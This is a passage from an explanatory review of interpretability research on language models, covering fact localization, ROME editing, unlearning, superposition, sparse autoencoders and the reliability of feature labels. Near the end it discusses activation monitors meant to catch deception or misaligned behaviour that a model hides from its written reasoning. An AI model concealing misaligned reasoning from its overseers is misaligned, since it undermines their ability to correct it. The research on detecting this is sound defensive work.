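But researchers still have to average over tokens or choose one. Suppose one unit has an activation of 12 at the last of 12 tokens and 0 at the others, while another has an activation of 1 at every token. Both average 1, but at the last token the first unit is 12 times as active. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the last token for the language localizer and averaged over all tokens for the arithmetic and theory of mind localizers. This choice could explain some of the difference in how well the localizers worked.

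Averaging over prompts can hide the fact that a unit responds to only some kinds of sentences. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for 60% of the sentences, 0 for the rest and 0 for every nonword list. Its t-statistic would be about 19, high enough to look like a strong general preference for language, even though the unit doesn't respond to 40% of the sentences. The group map of Broca's area has a similar problem, except that it averages over people instead of sentences. Researchers can address the problem in a similar way, by examining each kind of sentence separately, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues did.

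An average over models doesn't establish a claim about each one. Tsvilodub and colleagues found their predicted effects after pooling all models and localizers, but not in every model. Averages over random draws of units also need care, because a few influential units can change the result. Jamaa and colleagues used 15 draws per model rather than three.

Some patterns do recur across models. Han and colleagues ranked pairs of tasks by how many neurons they share, and the rankings from different models correlated at 0.70 on average. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that language units lie in similar layers before and after a model is further trained to follow instructions. None of these studies retrained the same model from different random starting values, which would be the closest equivalent to scanning a second person.

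## Stored facts in language models: locating them and editing them

A single fact is a much narrower thing to locate than language. If a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", that knowledge must come from its weights, the numbers set during training. In the early 2020s, researchers tried to find the weights responsible by interfering with models while they answered, which gives causal evidence that a brain scan alone can't. One editing method could make a model answer "Paris" instead, but later tests showed that the edit worked almost as well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

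These models are transformers, and each layer has two kinds of module. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module, also called an MLP, processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total for each token, and the model predicts the next word from the final total at the last token.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which runs the same prompt in three ways:

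1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record all its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one internal state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The model computes everything after that as usual.

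They repeat the third run for every token and layer. The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A state that raised it to 0.5 would have recovered 54% of the loss.

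Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only the feed-forward modules' output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues also repeated the restoration while holding the feed-forward modules at that token in their noisy condition. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention in its noisy condition did not produce this pattern. The early states therefore seem to affect the output through the feed-forward modules in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these modules recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies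 the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact

To test this, they developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix of a feed-forward module, W, as a store of paired vectors. Given a key k that represents a subject, the matrix returns a value Wk that carries information about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the subject's key k\*, searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and replaces W with

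Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the change to other subjects as small as possible. If C were the identity matrix, any subject whose key is at right angles to k\* would keep its old value exactly.

On a set of 10,000 facts, the model gave the desired answer in 22.2% of cases before editing with ROME and 99.8% after. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did nearly as well (99.6%). ROME did better than the other methods on a harder set of false statements. Its edits carried over to rewordings without spreading to other subjects, while the other methods achieved only one of these. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the middle layers store facts.

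ROME is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still build on it. Its successor MEMIT spreads the edit over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the edit to leave chosen other knowledge intact. ROME's evidence about where facts are stored has held up less well than its editing method.

### The best layer to edit

Hase and colleagues tested the connection between tracing and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly and measured each layer's tracing effect for each fact, restoring five adjacent layers at once. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers between 1 and 28. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effect for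 that fact.

Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained.

| Known about the edit | Variation in success explained |
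|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures may understate how useful tracing is, because ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the larger gains came from an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, in which the editor trains the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

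Meng and colleagues chose where to edit from a trace averaged over many facts, much as a neuroscientist might read a location from a group map. For many individual facts in GPT-J, the largest tracing effects were in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Individual maps helped clarify the location of function in Broca's area, but tracing individual facts in GPT-J was no better a guide to where to edit than the average. Layer 6 was a good place to edit even for facts that tracing located in other layers.

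### Why both findings can be right

Because each layer adds to a running total, an edit can change the model's answer without changing the weights that produced it. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 2 points for "Seattle", no other layer adds anything, and the model gives the answer with the most points. Tracing correctly identifies layers 5 to 9, because restoring their output brings back Seattle's 10 points. If an editor then changes layer 3 so that it adds 15 points for "Paris", the model answers "Paris", even though layer 3 never contained anything about Seattle and layers 5 to 9 still add their 10 points for it. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers *could* store a fact and some of them happen to.

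The example also shows why restoring a running total is weaker evidence than restoring a module's output. The total after layer 12 contains all 10 points, so restoring it brings back the full answer, even though layers 10 to 12 contributed nothing. The information passes through that state, as visual signals pass through the optic nerve. Meng and colleagues' experiment with the noisy modules partly addresses this problem, but a module that helps produce an answer may still be passing on or reformatting what earlier layers supplied.

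A successful edit is also poor evidence of where the fact was stored. ROME worked almost equally well in nearly every layer tested, whether or not the layer seemed to hold the fact, so the Bayes factor for a successful edit must be close to 1.

A state that restores the right answer has certainly affected that answer, whereas an active region in a scan may have had no effect on the behavior being studied. To conclude that a component holds the fact, researchers also need to know whether other components would pass the same test, and whether removing this one makes the model fail every question that depends on the fact. If the model still answers correctly after the removal, the component may still have held the fact, because a backup pathway may have taken over.

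### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already made a more precise claim about BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words. They reported that about four neurons in its feed-forward modules express a given fact, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" looked for the neurons BERT uses to recall individual facts. It gave BERT several wordings of each fact with the answer blanked out. For each neuron, the method raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly each step affected the probability of the right answer. It kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron in at least 70% of the wordings. The 70% cutoff was then adjusted until each type of fact had between two and five neurons on average.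 The method found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but the adjustment would have produced a small number in any case, so the result doesn't show how compactly BERT stores facts.

Silencing the neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Activity alone was almost useless for finding neurons that influenced an answer. When Dai and colleagues chose the most active neurons instead, which is the closest equivalent of an fMRI activation map, silencing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%. Those neurons were also nearly as active for random text (2.24) as for sentences that expressed the fact (2.47).

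An answer can drop 29% in probability, for example from 0.5 to about 0.36 for "Dublin", and may still be the most probable answer. When Dai and colleagues rewrote the neurons' weights to insert a new answer, it ranked first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote the weights of random neurons.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. It picked out the same neuron in BERT for every noun they paired with "these" or "those", and another neuron for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron may track which words occur together more than grammar. Silencing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the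 model's choices between a singular and a plural word.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether a ROME edit applies to other ways of expressing the same fact. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but when the sentence began with "Ottawa", it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended seeing a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The second failure is unsurprising, because ROME builds its key from the words of the subject, and "tooth pain" may produce a different key from "toothache".

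They conclude that feed-forward modules store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their tests show that ROME changed something narrower than a fact, and that a few influential neurons can also be found for things other than facts. The tests are weaker evidence about how facts are stored. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, in which case ROME changed only one of the two.

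### Deleting facts planted in known weights

An override may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact, but not for deleting a private phone number. Unlearning is meant to remove particular information from a trained model while preserving everything else. Many unlearning methods try to locate the information and then change only the weights that appear to store it.

To test whether a localization method finds the right place, researchers need to know where the information is. They can't rely on another localization method for the answer, because the two could agree and both be wrong. Two groups solved this by planting information in weights they had chosen beforehand.

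Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two models on questions and answers about invented authors. They first taught the models the 90% of the material to be kept, updating all the weights. They then taught them the remaining 10%, updating only a random tenth of the value vectors in the feed-forward modules. Finally, they tried to remove that 10% by changing either the same vectors or an equally large random set of other vectors.

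Unlearning at the fact's true location made no detectable difference compared with unlearning at a random one. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the balance between forgetting and retention was about the same at both locations, and every p-value was above 0.3. In one typical comparison, the score was 0.593 at the true location and 0.586 at the random one, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. This is a stronger challenge to localized unlearning than Hase and colleagues' result, because a poor method of finding the fact can't explain it.

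Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about location. They planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They assigned each of six groups of people its own random 5% of the eligible weights, and selected three groups whose details were to be deleted. They then scored the weights on measures of how much and in which direction unlearning had changed them. For each measure, they calculated how often a weight that held the details to be deleted scored higher than one that did not, with 0.5 representing chance.

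For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three current methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515. It stopped the model from giving the addresses but changed weights almost indiscriminately. A simpler method that was given the true location scored 0.915, which is unsurprising because it could change only those weights. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models further on a separate set of personal details and asked for each deleted address up to 200 times. The simpler method resulted in the fewest leaked addresses.

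The two results are more compatible than they first appear. When Lee and colleagues measured what the models answered after unlearning, SimNPO also did nearly as well as the method that was given the location. The advantage of using the true location appeared when someone tried to restore the information. In the Space Needle example, an edit to layer 3 changes the answer but leaves Seattle's 10 points in place, so further training might undo the edit.

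The evidence for this advantage is limited. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery just as well as the informed method. The methods also differed in how they trained the model to forget, so location may not explain the whole difference for email addresses. A clearer test would include a random location for comparison, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to recover the forgotten information, as Boglioni and colleagues did. Even that test would not show whether ordinary training, which updates all the weights, stores facts in any compact location.

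### Locating the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) provide the best evidence that localization can help with editing facts a model learned through ordinary training. They argue that causal tracing goes wrong because it measures only effects on the final answer, so it may favour components that turn a fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. If an edit blocks only the components that produce the answer, the model may still reveal the old fact when asked a different question.

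They trained a probe at each layer of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict from the model's activations whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or football. They took the layers where the probe's accuracy rose steeply as the place where the model looks up the sport. They then trained only the feed-forward modules in those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and compared the result with edits of equal size at places chosen by causal tracing.

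Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where their accuracy was more than 40% higher than that of the other localization methods. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited by causal tracing, but much less well after edits to the lookup layers. Unlike the other two tests, this comparison is partly circular, because the lookup layers were also chosen using probes.

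The advantage did not appear in every test. When the task was reassigning every player of one sport to golf, most ways of choosing where to edit worked about equally well. On a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered too little after any of the edits to distinguish between them, although the lookup edits again did best on multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues also confirmed the earlier doubts about causal tracing, finding that edits guided by it often did no better than updating the whole model.

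Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, found a similar difference between hiding and removing knowledge. They identified hundreds of vectors in two models' weights that seemed to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly removing the vectors took away the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts.

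### Locations that move, and locations chosen in advance

A location can also go out of date, because further training changes the model. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly mapped which components mattered for a task while they fine-tuned two models. The set of important attention components changed considerably, even for tasks the models could already do well, while the set of important feed-forward components changed much less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a map made before training is inadequate for guiding it. That seems right for skills that depend on attention, but their results suggest that maps of facts in feed-forward modules last longer. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing selected attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module, removes particular capabilities.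 After more training, those capabilities may depend on different heads.

Developers can avoid the search by deciding during training where knowledge should go. For *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia with a technique that directs what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved set of weights. They varied the share of training steps that used the technique from none to all. The more they used it, the more the model's internal representations of biology differed from those of other topics.

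Wybitul and colleagues then applied three standard unlearning methods, none of which used information about which weights were reserved. Under two of the methods, the models with the most separate representations lost about a quarter as much knowledge of other topics as the ordinary model did for the same amount of forgotten biology. Under the third, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as they did, and the error ranges overlapped. The special training may have changed more than the separation, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models. Boglioni and colleagues similarly recommend confining sensitive data to known weights from the start.

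## Neurons that mix concepts: resolution in artificial networks

Silencing a neuron to remove one fact is safe only if the neuron does nothing else, and many neurons seem to do several things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Like a voxel, a polysemantic neuron combines several signals into one reading, but the mixing has a different cause.

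### Three concepts in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three unrelated concepts: French text, baseball and chemistry. Each concept gets a direction 120 degrees from the other two. French is (1, 0), baseball is (−0.5, 0.87) and chemistry is (−0.5, −0.87), where the numbers are the activations of neuron 1 and neuron 2. If a text contains several concepts, their vectors add up. To read out a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in the concept's direction and adds the results.

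| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French readout | Baseball readout | Chemistry readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and baseball | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readouts of −0.5 are interference between the concepts. They do no harm when only one concept is present, because the later layer can set negative values to zero. But in a French text about baseball, the readouts for French and baseball are each half what they should be, and a text with all three concepts gives the same readouts as a text with none.

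The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each concept independently appears in 1% of texts, about 1% of the texts with at least one concept contain more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, the figure is 57%. In earlier work, Anthropic researchers found that small networks learn to store concepts this way when each concept is rare.

The scanner mixes the signals in a voxel, but they remain separate in the brain. In the example, the network itself mixes the concepts. Its later layers receive only the two activations, and a sharper instrument would not reveal a separate French signal inside neuron 1. However, measuring the activations loses no information, whereas the monkey scans lost face identity. If a later layer can pick out a concept, a researcher with the full list of activations can in principle do so too, but first has to find the right direction.

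A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which few neurons, or only one, could be active at a time. The neurons still mixed concepts, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common concepts, each of which determines a different next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model can predict that concept's word with certainty but can give each of the other three words a probability of only 1/3. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the model can always give the correct word a probability of 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the mixed neuron.

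### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

To look for the directions, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. The encoder turns the vector of neuron activations, x, into a list of feature activations:

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Training sets the weights Wₑ and the offsets b and bₑ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be silent at any moment. The decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ, each of length 1:

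x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with every active feature and so favours representing each input with few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent, so they have to interpret the features afterwards.

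In the example, an autoencoder with three features can recover the three original directions. A French text then sets one feature to 1 and the other two to 0, although neither neuron responds only to French.

In real models, the reconstruction is imperfect, and anything the autoencoder fails to reproduce is missing from the list of features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when the best reconstructions then available replace its activations at one layer. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but noted that it is difficult to convert the drop in performance into computing power.

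Bushnaq thought that many people had missed the problem because most papers reported losses on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing the loss takes far more training when it is already low. An autoencoder might miss half or more of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit.

### A resolution that the researcher chooses

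Researchers also have to choose how many features the dictionary has. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons.

A larger dictionary can add features for combinations of concepts, rather than just giving a sharper picture of the same concepts. Suppose the example autoencoder has room for a fourth feature. The directions for French and baseball add up to (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. With the original three features, an exact reconstruction of a French text about baseball needs two active features and has a penalty of 2λ. A fourth feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) reconstructs the same text with a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours a feature for French texts about baseball, although the network stored only French and baseball as separate concepts.

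In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their dictionary with 4,096 features, for the same language model, had three. One responded mainly to digits, another mainly to letters, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text.

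The fourth feature in the example also creates a gap in the feature for French. Halving the penalty requires the French feature to stay inactive on French text about baseball. This is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a narrower one fires instead. David Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024, using features for the first letters of words. One feature responded to words that begin with S but not to "short", which had its own feature.

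Both effects matter for localization. If a researcher removes the French feature and the model still handles French texts about baseball, the model may seem to have a backup for French, when the dictionary has assigned those texts to another feature. Voxels can shrink only until each contains a single neuron, which sets a natural limit, but no dictionary size is known at which each feature corresponds to a single concept. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They think features have some existence beyond a single model, because similar ones turn up in different models.

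### The case for single neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. If so, tracing how a model reaches an answer need not require many more neurons than features.

In October, Nick Cammarata published a broader challenge, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

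The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were.

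He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. One neuron in a small network might respond to cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the strongest evidence in the essay because it tests a prediction of superposition. But the result may not apply to language models, which have far more concepts to represent than an image classifier.

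Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he judged each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much each change contributed to the difference.

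### What counts as one concept

Cammarata offers his percentages only as a rough guide, acknowledging that they depend on how strong an activation has to be to matter and on which inputs belong together. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He considers it reasonable for a neuron to grow from one concept to its neighbours in this way. These groupings are less arbitrary than a mixture of Korean text and academic citations, but a lenient judge can connect many pairs of inputs.

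Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes neurons look less mixed. In the worked example, neuron 2 is positive for baseball and negative for chemistry, so each of its poles responds to one concept. The positive pole of neuron 1 responds only to French, while its negative pole responds to both baseball and chemistry. Three of the four poles therefore respond to a single concept, although the example stores three unrelated concepts in two neurons. If we ignore activations weaker than 0.6, the mixed pole disappears, leaving only single-concept poles.

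A figure of 90% therefore can't rule out superposition. It is evidence against a more extreme form in which each neuron responds strongly to dozens of unrelated concepts, because most poles would then be mixed. The measurement would not detect concepts represented only by weak activations spread over many neurons.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata also co-wrote, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weak activations matter. Their test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on the strong activations. Bushnaq's warning about linear scales applies here too, since a small percentage rise in a good model's loss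 can cancel the improvement from a lot of training.

Tigges and colleagues also defined a neuron's function differently, by tracing which earlier components make it fire and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Two very different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal influence than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

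In another test, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, but a description can pass the test without being precise. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the judge misses 5% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron.

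The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

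The same study found that the 7.8% of activations remaining in Tigges and colleagues' work rises to about 18% when the count includes a group of neurons that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, which is active for every token. It also raised the possibility that expert neurons look selective partly because the model has already sorted the tokens, sending each expert only some of them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

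These results show that explaining a large model's output may require tracking a great many neurons. The title overstates the results, because they don't show that any of those neurons mixes unrelated concepts.

### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they contribute to a model's output rather than by what makes them fire. Each neuron has a fixed output vector. When the neuron fires, it multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap used a tool that translates these vectors into words.

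One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it adds "John" to the output. The neuron therefore has one concept when judged by its output, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

If the neurons in the worked example wrote to the output along the same directions, neuron 1 would push towards both baseball and chemistry whenever it was negative, and neuron 2 would have to cancel the unwanted part. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, as neuron 1 would here, in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against superposition more directly than Cammarata's percentage does.

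However, a neuron could pass this test and still have different effects on different occasions, because a negative activation reverses its output vector. The test also doesn't show that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. By contrast, Dai and colleagues reported about four neurons per fact in BERT. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons even if each is easy to interpret.

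*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* gives another reason to look beyond single neurons. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text did better than keyword searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can combine many neurons, so some of the useful information probably lies in combinations, though the classifiers also had the advantage of the labels.

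The 2026 evidence suggests that arbitrary mixing is much less common in modern language models than it seemed in 2023. Researchers disagree about how much this changes. According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a lot, researchers will still need autoencoders or similar methods to find them.

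### How far a complete account has come

Even if researchers understood each neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons interact, which in the largest Gemma 3 model could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, also quoted by *Media Monitor*, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

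Anthropic's interpretability team, which published *Towards Monosemanticity*, long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the past year because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and safety work has become more urgent. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. It has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

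## Reading a model's state from a labelled feature or probe

A monitor that reads a model's activations can warn of deception only if researchers know which activations accompany deception. For features, they usually rely on a short description, or label, such as "harmful requests", and treat the feature's activity as a sign that the model is processing a harmful request. This is reverse inference with a feature in place of a brain region. Its reliability depends on how often the feature is active when the concept is absent, which the usual way of writing labels doesn't measure.

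### How a feature gets its label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe the standard procedure, which researchers first used for neurons and now use for the features of sparse autoencoders as well:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Collect a few dozen passages at most, mainly those with the strongest activations.
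3. Ask a person or a language model to describe what the passages have in common.
4. Give the description to another language model and score how well it predicts the feature's activity in new text.

Step 2 leaves out most of what the feature does. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 of 100,000 passages. The 50 strongest activations all come from passages about baseball, so the feature gets the label "baseball". Only 190 of the 950 weaker activations come from passages about baseball.

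| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| About baseball | 240 | 2,160 |
| About something else | 760 | 96,840 |

Only 24% of the passages that activate the feature are about baseball, and the feature is active on only 10% of baseball passages. A researcher who reads the top 50 passages will see no sign of either problem. The Bayes factor is about 13, which counts as strong evidence by the convention used for Broca's area, but baseball is so rare that an activation still usually occurs on a passage about something else.

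Ignoring weak activations would fix the false positives but make the feature miss more passages about baseball. If only the 50 strongest activations counted, all of them would come from passages about baseball, but the feature would catch just 2% of such passages.

Some researchers now sample passages from a wider range of activation strengths. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives the labelling model 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. It also tests labels on passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one fires, which are harder than random text to distinguish from passages that activate the feature. But researchers still often give the most weight to strong activations. *SAEVerbalizer*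 (2026), for example, instructs a judge model to treat the most strongly activating words as "the primary evidence".

### One neuron in several text collections

The strongest activations also depend on which texts researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at which ones activated neurons in its last layer most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia gave a date and then described an event, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

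Pairs of annotators tested how common this is by looking for patterns in lists of ten sentences, without knowing whether a list held top activations or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists from neurons but in only 14% of the random lists. So the patterns were mostly real, but they differed between text collections, and each neuron had 2.5 of them on average. Random directions in the activation space, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns about as often (82%). A coherent list of top sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role.

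Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each collection of sentences occupies its own part of the activation space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, and the topic differs between collections. They also blame annotators' readiness to see patterns, which varied widely between annotators.

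Some relationships held in all four collections. For pairs of a neuron and a word, the team checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but they are much rarer than they appear in a single collection.

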